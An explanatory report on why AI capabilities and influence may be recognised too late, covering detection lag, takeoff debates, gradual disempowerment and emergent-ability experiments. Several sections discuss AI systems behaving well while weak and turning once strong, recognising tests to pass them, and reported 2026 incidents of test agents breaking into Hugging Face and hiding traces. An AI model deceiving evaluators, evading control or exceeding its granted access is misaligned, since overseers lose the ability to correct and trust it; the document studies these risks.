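# Why AI capabilities and influence may be noticed late, and what the warning signs would be

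## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Some researchers argue that people may not find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do until it already holds influence that is hard to take back. The argument concerns systems with broad abilities, such as the language models behind chatbots. It depends on when an ability arrives, when anyone notices it, and how long a response takes. The worry is old. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* the one time he wrote of machines taking control. The worry became a news story in July 2026, when AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

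Opinions differ widely on how bad things could get. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing sceptics of technological doom reply that new risks usually look a lot like old ones, and that they see little sign of AI agents acting of their own volition. The argument that AI capabilities and influence may be noticed late is more modest than Christiano's, and doesn't require a takeover or an AI with a will of its own.

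In January, a hypothetical hospital buys an AI scheduling assistant, which reads the clinic calendars and suggests appointment times for a clerk to book. In February, the hospital lets the assistant make the bookings itself. In March, it lets the assistant move staff between shifts, in April message patients, and in May allocate beds and order supplies for the next week's operations. In June, the hospital closes its manual booking desk because nobody has used it for weeks. Each step saves somebody time, and none looks reckless on its own.

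### Capability and influence

*Capability* means what a system can do when it has the tools, instructions and effort that bring out its best performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more loosely, as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The stricter definition matters here because an assistant that handles a vague request badly may handle a careful one well, and the hospital should plan for the better performance. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to show its full ability.

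*General-purpose AI* is an AI system that can do many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's scheduling assistant has put a calendar screen on top of a general-purpose model that can also write code, draft letters and dispute a bill with an insurer. The hospital has then bought all of those abilities, even if the product looks narrow and was advertised only for scheduling.

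An *agent* is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Bengio and colleagues add in their glossary that agents work with little to no human oversight. It seems better to leave oversight out of the definition, because the hospital decides how much oversight the assistant gets and can change that without changing the model.

*Influence* is a system's power to affect outcomes, and it has three sources. Access is what the system can read and change. Authority is what it may decide without approval. Dependence is what people can no longer easily do without it. The assistant had access in January and gained authority month by month from February. Nobody chose to make the clerks dependent on it, but by June they had forgotten the old procedure or moved to other jobs. *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, an opinion piece by Tondapu, the founder of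 a software firm, distinguishes access from authority with the example of a bank, where a system that flags a suspicious payment supplies information and one that can freeze the account exercises authority.

An AI system's capability doesn't determine how much influence it has. A mediocre program that allocates every bed in a hospital has far more influence than a brilliant model on a disconnected computer, which affects almost nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats a system's capabilities and propensities as "intrinsic" factors, which researchers still understand poorly, and concentrates on "extrinsic" ones, such as how people use the system and the environment it runs in.

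The stakes are highest in *critical infrastructure*, the systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. A hospital is part of this infrastructure, but in January nobody would have said the same of its appointment software. The assistant became infrastructure when the hospital could no longer run a normal day without it.

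### The four premises and the conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. Abilities may arrive suddenly, or people may see them late.
2. Broad ability can turn into influence quickly, because people can put the same system to many uses.
3. Influence is harder to withdraw than to grant.
4. Institutions act more slowly than these first three steps unfold.

The conclusion is that the people responsible for an AI system may recognise what it can do only after it has influence that is hard to take back.

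The argument that AI could gain influence quickly rests on the low cost of adding new uses. The hospital would have to buy, install and test separate programs for bookings, shifts and beds, whereas a general-purpose assistant may need only a new permission for each new use. But the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, describes a chain that runs from technology to access to adoption, and only then to wider effects. Obstacles such as upfront costs, uncertain returns and resistance from staff slow adoption, and they are the best reasons to doubt that ability quickly turns into influence.

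An administrator can cancel the assistant's permissions in a minute, but withdrawal is hard when the clerks have left and other departments base their own plans on the assistant's output. A hospital that keeps the manual desk staffed and practises using it can still switch the assistant off at any time. The difficulty of withdrawal therefore depends partly on choices that organisations make in advance.

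The same UN panel argues that institutions built to oversee static models and software with a person in the loop do not fit agents that act in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that slows even a well-run institution. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A slow institution can still keep up if it sets rules in advance. For example, a hospital committee that meets four times a year could rule that every new permission lapses after 90 days unless somebody renews it.

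How much of this does the conclusion really need? A little arithmetic helps. Let *D* be the *detection lag*, the time between an event and the moment the responsible people recognise it. Let *R* be the time they then need to decide and act. Let *H* be the time from the event until withdrawal becomes costly. Taken strictly, the conclusion says that recognition itself comes too late:

*D* > *H*

A weaker version, quite bad enough in practice, says that action comes too late:

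*D* + *R* > *H*

Suppose that in January the assistant became able to write small programs that alter other hospital systems, but nobody realised this until April, a detection lag of three months. The safety committee needed four more months to restrict the assistant. The hospital therefore recognised the capability before the manual desk closed in June, but couldn't act on it until August. To act before the desk closed, it would have had to notice within a month.

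Late or sudden ability lengthens *D*, quick spread shortens *H*, and slow institutions lengthen *R*. These three premises can partly substitute for one another. A very slow committee, for example, can respond too late even when everyone notices the ability immediately. The weaker version needs slow institutions only to the extent that the other delays leave time to respond, and the strict version needs them only where they delay detection. Both versions need the premise that influence becomes hard to withdraw. If it stays easy to withdraw, a response never comes too late, and a long detection lag matters only because of the harm that occurs in the meantime.

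The argument does not require sudden progress, since smooth progress still leads to the conclusion if nobody is measuring it or if the response takes years. But smooth progress also counts against the conclusion, because people can extrapolate from it. If in November the hospital correctly predicts an ability that arrives in January, *D* is negative and the committee has a head start. The premises must also hold for the same system over the same period. The conclusion does not follow if the startling result comes from a model that nobody has connected to anything, while the heavy reliance is on a different, well-understood program.

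### What counts as loss of control

Hard-to-withdraw influence is a milder condition than *loss of control*, a term that writers use for very different things. This report takes its definition from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...". The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might come, and the panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

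Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly. In their glossary, one or more general-purpose systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". If the hospital's assistant ignored instructions for two days before technicians stopped it, those two days would meet the UN definition but not this one. The number of cases, and even whether any have happened, can therefore depend on the definition.

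*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, in severity and duration. Cases range from a chatbot that gets around a guardrail to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. That seems right, so anyone making a claim about loss of control should say how much control people lost and for how long.

The term does not imply a rebellion. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from cases where organisations automate too much to allow proper oversight. The hospital is drifting towards the second case, since its assistant has done only what people allowed.

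### Three claims that need different warning signs

A *warning sign* is an observation that can be made before a harm occurs and that should raise the estimated chance of that harm. *Lead time* is the time between the first usable warning sign and the harm it warns of. Intelligence analysts have long called the work of watching for such signs "indications and warning", and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the phrase to AI.

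A warning sign is something that turns up more often when a harm is on its way than when it is not. The harm may still be unlikely after the sign appears. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use scheduling assistants, and 10 of those hospitals will end up unable to work without them. The sign is that staff stop checking the rota before it goes out, which happens in 8 of those 10 hospitals and in 99 of the other 990. A manager who sees the sign should raise the estimated chance of dependence from 1% to about 7.5% (8 out of 107). The other 99 hospitals that show the sign will not become dependent. A sign like this justifies a cheap precaution, such as keeping the manual scheduling desk open, much sooner than it justifies scrapping the assistant.

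Which signs are worth watching depends on what one thinks is happening, and people often run three separate claims together.

*An ability appears suddenly.* The vendor updates the model overnight, and the assistant can now build a full monthly rota, a task at which every earlier version failed. Researchers call an ability an *emergent capability* when smaller or earlier models lack it, later models have it, and extrapolation from the earlier models did not predict it. Counting finished rotas gives no lead time, because the count stays at zero until the day it jumps. To get an earlier sign, the vendor might record how many shifts were correct in each failed rota, or test unfinished versions of the model during training. If none of those measures changes before the jump, the only protection left is to test each new version before giving it any permissions.

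*An ability grows gradually, but people measure it late.* The assistant's ability to write programs that alter other hospital systems might have grown gradually over several versions while nobody thought to ask for such a program. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that simple techniques discovered after training can improve a model's performance dramatically. The warning sign is therefore a gap between official test results and what determined users get out of the same model. A rising score on an old, unchanged model is a particularly clear case, because only the measurement has improved.

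*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before any public release. It can add to the delay. The company behind the hospital's assistant may have used the model on its own work for months, and its engineers may know what the model can do before the hospital or any regulator does. The detection lag therefore depends on who is doing the detecting, and it shortens for outsiders only if the company tells them what it has found.

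*Influence grows gradually without any new ability.* The hospital assistant's influence grew this way from January to June, and the model could have been identical throughout. If so, a weekly capability test would have given the same score each time, which might have reassured a manager. The signs are in the hospital's records: the list of permissions, the share of the assistant's decisions that a person reviews, and the date when staff last ran a full day without it. A November 2026 Hindustan Times explainer on loss-of-control incidents likewise says that they can happen suddenly or build up as human monitoring weakens. Of the three claims, this one depends least on AI research, because a hospital administrator can check it without knowing how the model works.

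## Theoretical reasons to expect sudden or hidden growth, and the replies

Most of the theory behind the argument is older than today's language models. It draws on general ideas about intelligence, economics and crowds, and some of the people who developed it have revised their views since the incidents of 2026. Much of the dispute is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from about that level to far beyond it.

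### Machines that design better machines

The classic argument for a sudden jump comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about such a machine and thought that human survival depended on building it early.

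"Unquestionably" is too strong. A better designer may also face harder design problems, and the definition doesn't determine which effect is larger. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, treated this as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much more ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

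A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further improvement *k* times as large. A first gain of one unit then leads to a total gain of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*), if *k* is below 1.

With *k* at 0.5 the total is 2 units, and with *k* at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something external stops it, such as a shortage of chips. A developer could therefore see useful but limited self-improvement for years, then make one modest advance that takes *k* from 0.9 to 1.1.

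Even then, the explosion might be slow. With *k* at 1.1, the gain per round takes about eight rounds to double. If each round means designing, training and testing a new model over six months, doubling takes four years. If a round takes three hours, doubling takes a day. Good's argument doesn't specify how long a round takes, and most of the disagreement about self-improvement is about that length. A developer can at least estimate *k* by recording how much each model speeds up work on the next, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes the figures.

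*Foom & Doom 1* makes a newer case for a sharp takeoff that doesn't need self-improvement ("foom" is slang for an explosive takeoff). The author guesses that a future kind of AI, which works differently from language models, might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and admits that this belief is unusual. Nobody would have deployed the system before it could take over, even inside the company that built it, so there would be no early accidents to learn from.

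One reply in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* is that new methods are usually enormously expensive when they first work. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody with a much bigger cluster of computers should have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. That seems likely, but a year is short, and the cluster's owner may have reasons to keep the system secret.

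### Good behaviour from a weak system

Bostrom argues that people may see AI's growth but misread it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical world in which AI drives trucks and guides military drones. Investigators blame accidents on the machines' poor judgement. Smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a more general system, tests it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), likes the results and lets it out.

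The *treacherous turn* is the point at which an AI's past good behaviour stops predicting what it will do. A weak AI with goals that its makers would reject has a reason to cooperate, because they could shut it down. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to resist them, and its record of good behaviour, though accurate, covers only the period when it was weak.

How much should a passed test reassure anyone, then? Suppose 10% of systems are strategic, meaning that they behave well in tests because they expect to gain from it later. A strategic system behaves well in a given test with probability 0.97, and any other system with probability 0.99, since ordinary systems make mistakes too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system is strategic after it passes is

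(0.10 × 0.97) / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.097 / 0.988 ≈ 9.8%.

The test has barely changed the figure, because both kinds of system nearly always pass. A failure would raise it from 10% to 25%.

Repeating the same test is of limited help, because a strategic system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. If the results were independent, 37 passes in a row would lower the estimated probability that the system is strategic to about 5%. But suppose that 97% of strategic systems recognise every test of this kind and never slip. An ordinary system has a 31% chance of at least one slip in 37 tests, so a perfect record would raise the estimate to about 13.5%.

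A useful test has to make strategic and ordinary systems behave differently. Testers might offer the system a chance to misbehave that looks worth taking and that it can't distinguish from a real one. If strategic systems decline the chance only 40% of the time and ordinary systems decline it 99% of the time, seeing a system decline lowers the estimated probability that it is strategic to 4.3%. Testers could instead examine the model's internal workings. If a detector flags 80% of strategic systems and 5% of ordinary ones, the probability would be 2.3% for an unflagged system and 64% for a flagged one. All these inputs are invented, and realistic traps will get harder to build as systems get better at spotting them.

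Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't by itself reveal the danger in one of Bostrom's cases. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for years it does so by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, the AI had no such plan to conceal. Testers would have needed to ask what it would do with options it hadn't yet thought of.

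Bostrom also suggests that an AI might malfunction in some reassuring way, so that engineers draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor. This makes the theory consistent with both good and bad behaviour, so it is a poor guide to warning signs. The theory also makes a more useful prediction, that systems will be able to hide their intentions before they do anything to reveal them. If their first attempts at deception are clumsy instead, people should catch some of them long before any system can deceive well.

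The 2026 incidents look more like the clumsy case. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that "rogue" agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". This is evidence against the strongest version of Bostrom's account, but it is weaker than it looks because an agent that hid its traces well would not be in the sample.

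### Why nobody may sound the alarm

Even plain evidence may not lead people to act together. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In Yudkowsky's interpretation, everyone tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried.

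Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell. The bell gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He predicts that there will be no equivalent signal before AGI exists. There will be signs, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. For example, the computer Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly showed that chess was easier to automate than people had thought.

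The public also cannot rely on experts to predict when a breakthrough will come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers.

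Yudkowsky chose these stories because the forecasts failed, and he acknowledges that people also said "decades away" when it was true. The stories show that experts can miss a breakthrough that is two years off, but we can't tell how often they do without a count of both failed and correct forecasts.

A reader commenting beneath the essay makes the more practical objection that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could likewise agree on a somewhat arbitrary trigger and rehearse the response, which would create the common knowledge that wouldn't arise on its own. Yudkowsky would probably answer with his "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution failing badly today will not become competent at the next shock, though this can be wrong about particular institutions.

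The reaction to the 2026 incidents partly supports each side. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public response to fairly small harms as fierce, so people did react to warning signs. But they also report that AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, while security practitioners mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Yudkowsky was right that experts would disagree about what they were seeing, but the strength of the reaction fits his account less well.

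### Weaker versions come first

The main reply to the idea of a sudden jump is that worse versions of almost everything come first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody should therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI, and that system would already transform the economy and military power. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for gradual growth in a similar debate with Yudkowsky a decade earlier.

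Christiano made the claim testable. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to overlook. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the two sides disagreed less than their reputations suggest.

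Yudkowsky's side often appeals to evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build rockets, which suggests that intelligence has some "secret sauce" that brings rapid gains to whoever finds it. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Christiano gives this argument some weight but thinks it leaves out optimisation for performance. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and sell each partial success.

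This seems a good answer for abilities that customers pay for, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody is aiming at, such as a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Customers don't pay for a half-working version of that, and developers may not be measuring it. The "slightly worse version" may also exist only in internal deployment, where outsiders can't see it. A later section covers measured emergence, which bears on how smoothly abilities develop within a single training run.

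Even a "slow" takeoff, in which capabilities rise continuously, could take only a few years or less. In his 2023 forecast *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance to less than three years, 25% to less than one year and 10% to less than three months, and called the last figure especially shaky. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply.

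Suppose *H*, as defined in the previous section, is three years. A government that needs one year to recognise the change and three more to respond will be too late, however smooth the curve is. World output may also be the wrong thing to watch, because people could give up control of important systems before growth picks up. National income did not change when the hypothetical hospital closed its booking desk. Christiano does not find gradual progress reassuring, as his estimate of the chance of a takeover shows.

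### Influence has to pass through slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but reject the inference that a powerful model would transform society within a few years. They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them each has its own speed limit. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, and people to keep control throughout.

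The obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital, such as cost and reluctant staff, make this plausible. In a 2026 interview by Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says more generally that a great many things have to go right between a rise in capability and a useful result. Each of these steps also tends to leave a contract, a permission or a budget line that an outsider can inspect. *At a glance*, the authors' list of their work, summarises one 2025 essay as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

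In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote published in July 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in became public, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a discontinuity would prove it wrong.

The break-in exposed a different gap. Slow adoption did nothing to hold back those OpenAI agents, because they were still being tested and no hospital or bank had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities advance, and so how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks.

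They stand by their *continuity hypothesis* that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the harm is still small. They think known methods of *control* (security measures that restrict what an agent can do, whatever its goals) would have prevented the break-in. They don't think the problem of controlling more capable agents is solved, and they want investment in research, usable tools and company governance, along with legal liability for what agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with agents' growing capabilities.

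That position is reasonable, but it changes what the original argument can support. Slow adoption limits the influence that people grant to AI, but not the access that an agent gains by breaking in. Protection against break-ins has to come from security, which can fail suddenly.

### A route that needs no jump

Slow, visible adoption can still end badly. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AI could gradually weaken people's control over the future without any sudden advance. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. Suppose the hospital tells its assistant to reduce waiting times. The assistant offers patients early appointments that many can't attend, so the recorded wait falls and managers think the change worked. As AI systems make more decisions and also report on the results, people find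 it harder to notice and correct the gap between the recorded results and the real ones.

The second half of that essay is closer to Bostrom's argument. Some systems may learn to seek influence because doing so produced good results in training. They would cooperate while it served their interests, until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack caused many of them to fail at once. This version requires systems that seek influence, but not a single superintelligent machine.

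Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop even that requirement. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. The changes also reinforce one another, because firms that gain from automation can use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

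Pensioners are some evidence against the theory that people would lose influence just because nobody needed their labour, since most do little paid work and many have considerable political power. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work and taxes. People might also keep legal ownership of the machines and use AI advisers to spot gradual, harmful changes, though a firm or country that acted on the advice when its competitors didn't could fall behind them. The theory rests mostly on historical analogy, and nobody has seen the full process happen.

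Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with Kulveit and colleagues that the change is slow. They differ over whether people will use the time.

### What each position predicts

| Position | What people should see beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, first inside AI companies | Returns shrink as models improve, or each round stays long |
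| Treacherous turn (Bostrom) | Test results improve with capability, and behaviour differs between obvious and realistic tests | Clumsy attempts at concealment appear well before skilled ones |
| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | Striking events occur and experts still dispute their meaning | One event before AGI produces broad agreement and prompt action |
| Slow takeoff (Christiano) | Weaker systems transform parts of the economy, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | AI goes from minor to dominant with little in between |
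| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Wide use trails capability by years, and failures become public while they are small | Agents gain serious influence that nobody granted, or self-improvement causes a jump |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions depend less on human work and judgement, even in years when models barely improve | People regularly take automated functions back at modest cost |

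A long run of good results on tests that a system can recognise as tests is consistent with both Bostrom's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's, so developers need tests it can't recognise to find out which is right. Faster AI research is consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a slow takeoff, which differ in whether the wider economy changes first.

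## Experiments on whether capabilities appear suddenly in training

The dispute over takeoff concerns whole economies, which nobody can rerun, but experiments can test whether a single ability improves gradually or appears suddenly as a model grows or trains. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, and much of the argument is about how to score the models' answers.

Language models learn by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A model's *loss* measures how bad its predictions are, and is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Loss falls along smooth curves, known as *scaling laws*, as developers add data, computing power and *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the curves don't show when a model will be able to do a particular task, such as filling in a hospital rota.

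### Abilities that stayed at chance, then jumped

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted published test results for several families of models against the computation used to train them. On dozens of tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing and the larger ones did much better. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, puts the full list of such abilities at 137.

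Experts can easily misread why a model lacks an ability, as one entry on the list shows. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 could not reliably beat guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with 540 billion parameters and without the main changes they had proposed.

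The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance but larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A safety rule that exempts models below a certain size would therefore need regular revision.

The plots also had few points. In early 2023 OpenAI offered outsiders four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. An ability could grow steadily across that gap and still appear to jump suddenly on the plot.

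### The case that scoring creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Two common metrics give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. *Exact match* gives a point only if every token of the answer is right, and *multiple-choice grade* only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

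For example, three successively larger models might give the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 30%, 45% and 55%. If a model gets 1 for giving the correct answer the higher probability and 0 otherwise, their grades are 0, 0 and 1, which looks like a sudden ability. The *Brier score* instead squares the difference between the correct answer's probability and 1, so lower is better. By this measure the same models improve gradually, scoring 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20.

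Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the models seemed to gain the ability to solve the longer problems suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. They also set many more questions and found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to detect such rare successes.

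They then turned to BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the original claims came. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics, since widely used metrics would account for most results of any kind. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

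The researchers also deliberately produced apparent jumps by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the networks appeared to gain the ability abruptly. They also warned that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that many combinations could still produce some jumps by chance.

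Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful. It argues only that some earlier reports of emergent abilities were mistaken, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that some other scientists thought the work hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

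### Fifty steps in a row

The mathematics behind exact match applies to any long task. If a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, the hospital's assistant would fill a rota of 50 shifts correctly with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting each shift right | Average number right out of 50 | Chance that the whole rota is right |
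|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95.1% |

The share of correct shifts rises modestly between the first row and the third, while perfect rotas go from almost never occurring to occurring more often than not. Nothing unusual has happened inside the model, and a vendor tracking *p* could have calculated the change in advance. Counting perfect rotas would have given little warning, since at *p* = 0.90 a test of 100 rotas has a 60% chance of producing no perfect ones. Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right about measurement.

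But suppose the 50 steps are a break-in to the hospital's computer network. If an attack that fails at step 38 does little harm, the hospital cares about the all-or-nothing score, which rises more than a hundredfold as the error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%. Knowing the cause of the jump helps people who were already measuring *p* on the right steps, but the jump is just as large for the hospital. An attacker who can retry easily also benefits sooner, since ten independent attempts at *p* = 0.95 have a 55% chance of at least one success.

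Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that steps aren't really independent. An agent that checks its own work may recover from a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. It is more worrying when the formula makes a task look easier than it is. Suppose the assistant gets 49 of a rota's 50 shifts right 99.9% of the time but always fails on the last, because it hasn't learned the rule about night work. It averages 97.9% of shifts right, so the formula predicts a perfect rota about 35% of the time, but it never produces one. Once it learns the rule, perfect rotas go from zero to 95%, while the average rises by only two points. Partial credit gives a useful warning only if the vendor looks at each kind of step separately. Even then, it gives no warning if the model learns the missing step abruptly, which is the possibility the rest of this research is about.

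### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Before Schaeffer's paper appeared, Wei and colleagues had re-marked three tasks that require a written answer, using measures that give credit for partly correct text. The jumps in performance remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably reply that some of these measures also distort gradual progress.

Sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved even in small models whose accuracy was near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on the wrong options as well as on the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. This early improvement therefore reflected less overconfidence rather than knowledge of the answers. Loss on the right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose.

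The Brier score can mislead in the same way. Its general form adds up the squared errors over all the options. With four options, a model that picks one at random and assigns it 100% probability averages 1.5, while a model that assigns every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the two exams, the probability that models gave to the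 correct answer also began to rise at about that point, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the sudden improvement.

Du's curves turn upward at the threshold and then climb gradually, so a developer who tests often would see the ability while it was still weak. Models of different sizes with the same loss also get about the same scores, which makes loss a better guide to ability than size. But the threshold loss of 2.2 is specific to one corpus and tokenizer, and a developer learns where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

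### Grokking and induction heads

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new examples, from guessing to perfect accuracy, that can come long after a network has fitted its training data. A typical experiment uses clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorises the sums it has seen and can only guess at the others. If the researchers keep training it, even though this seems not to help, it eventually starts to answer the unseen sums correctly. Anyone who tested the network just after it had memorised the examples would have concluded that it couldn't learn the rule.

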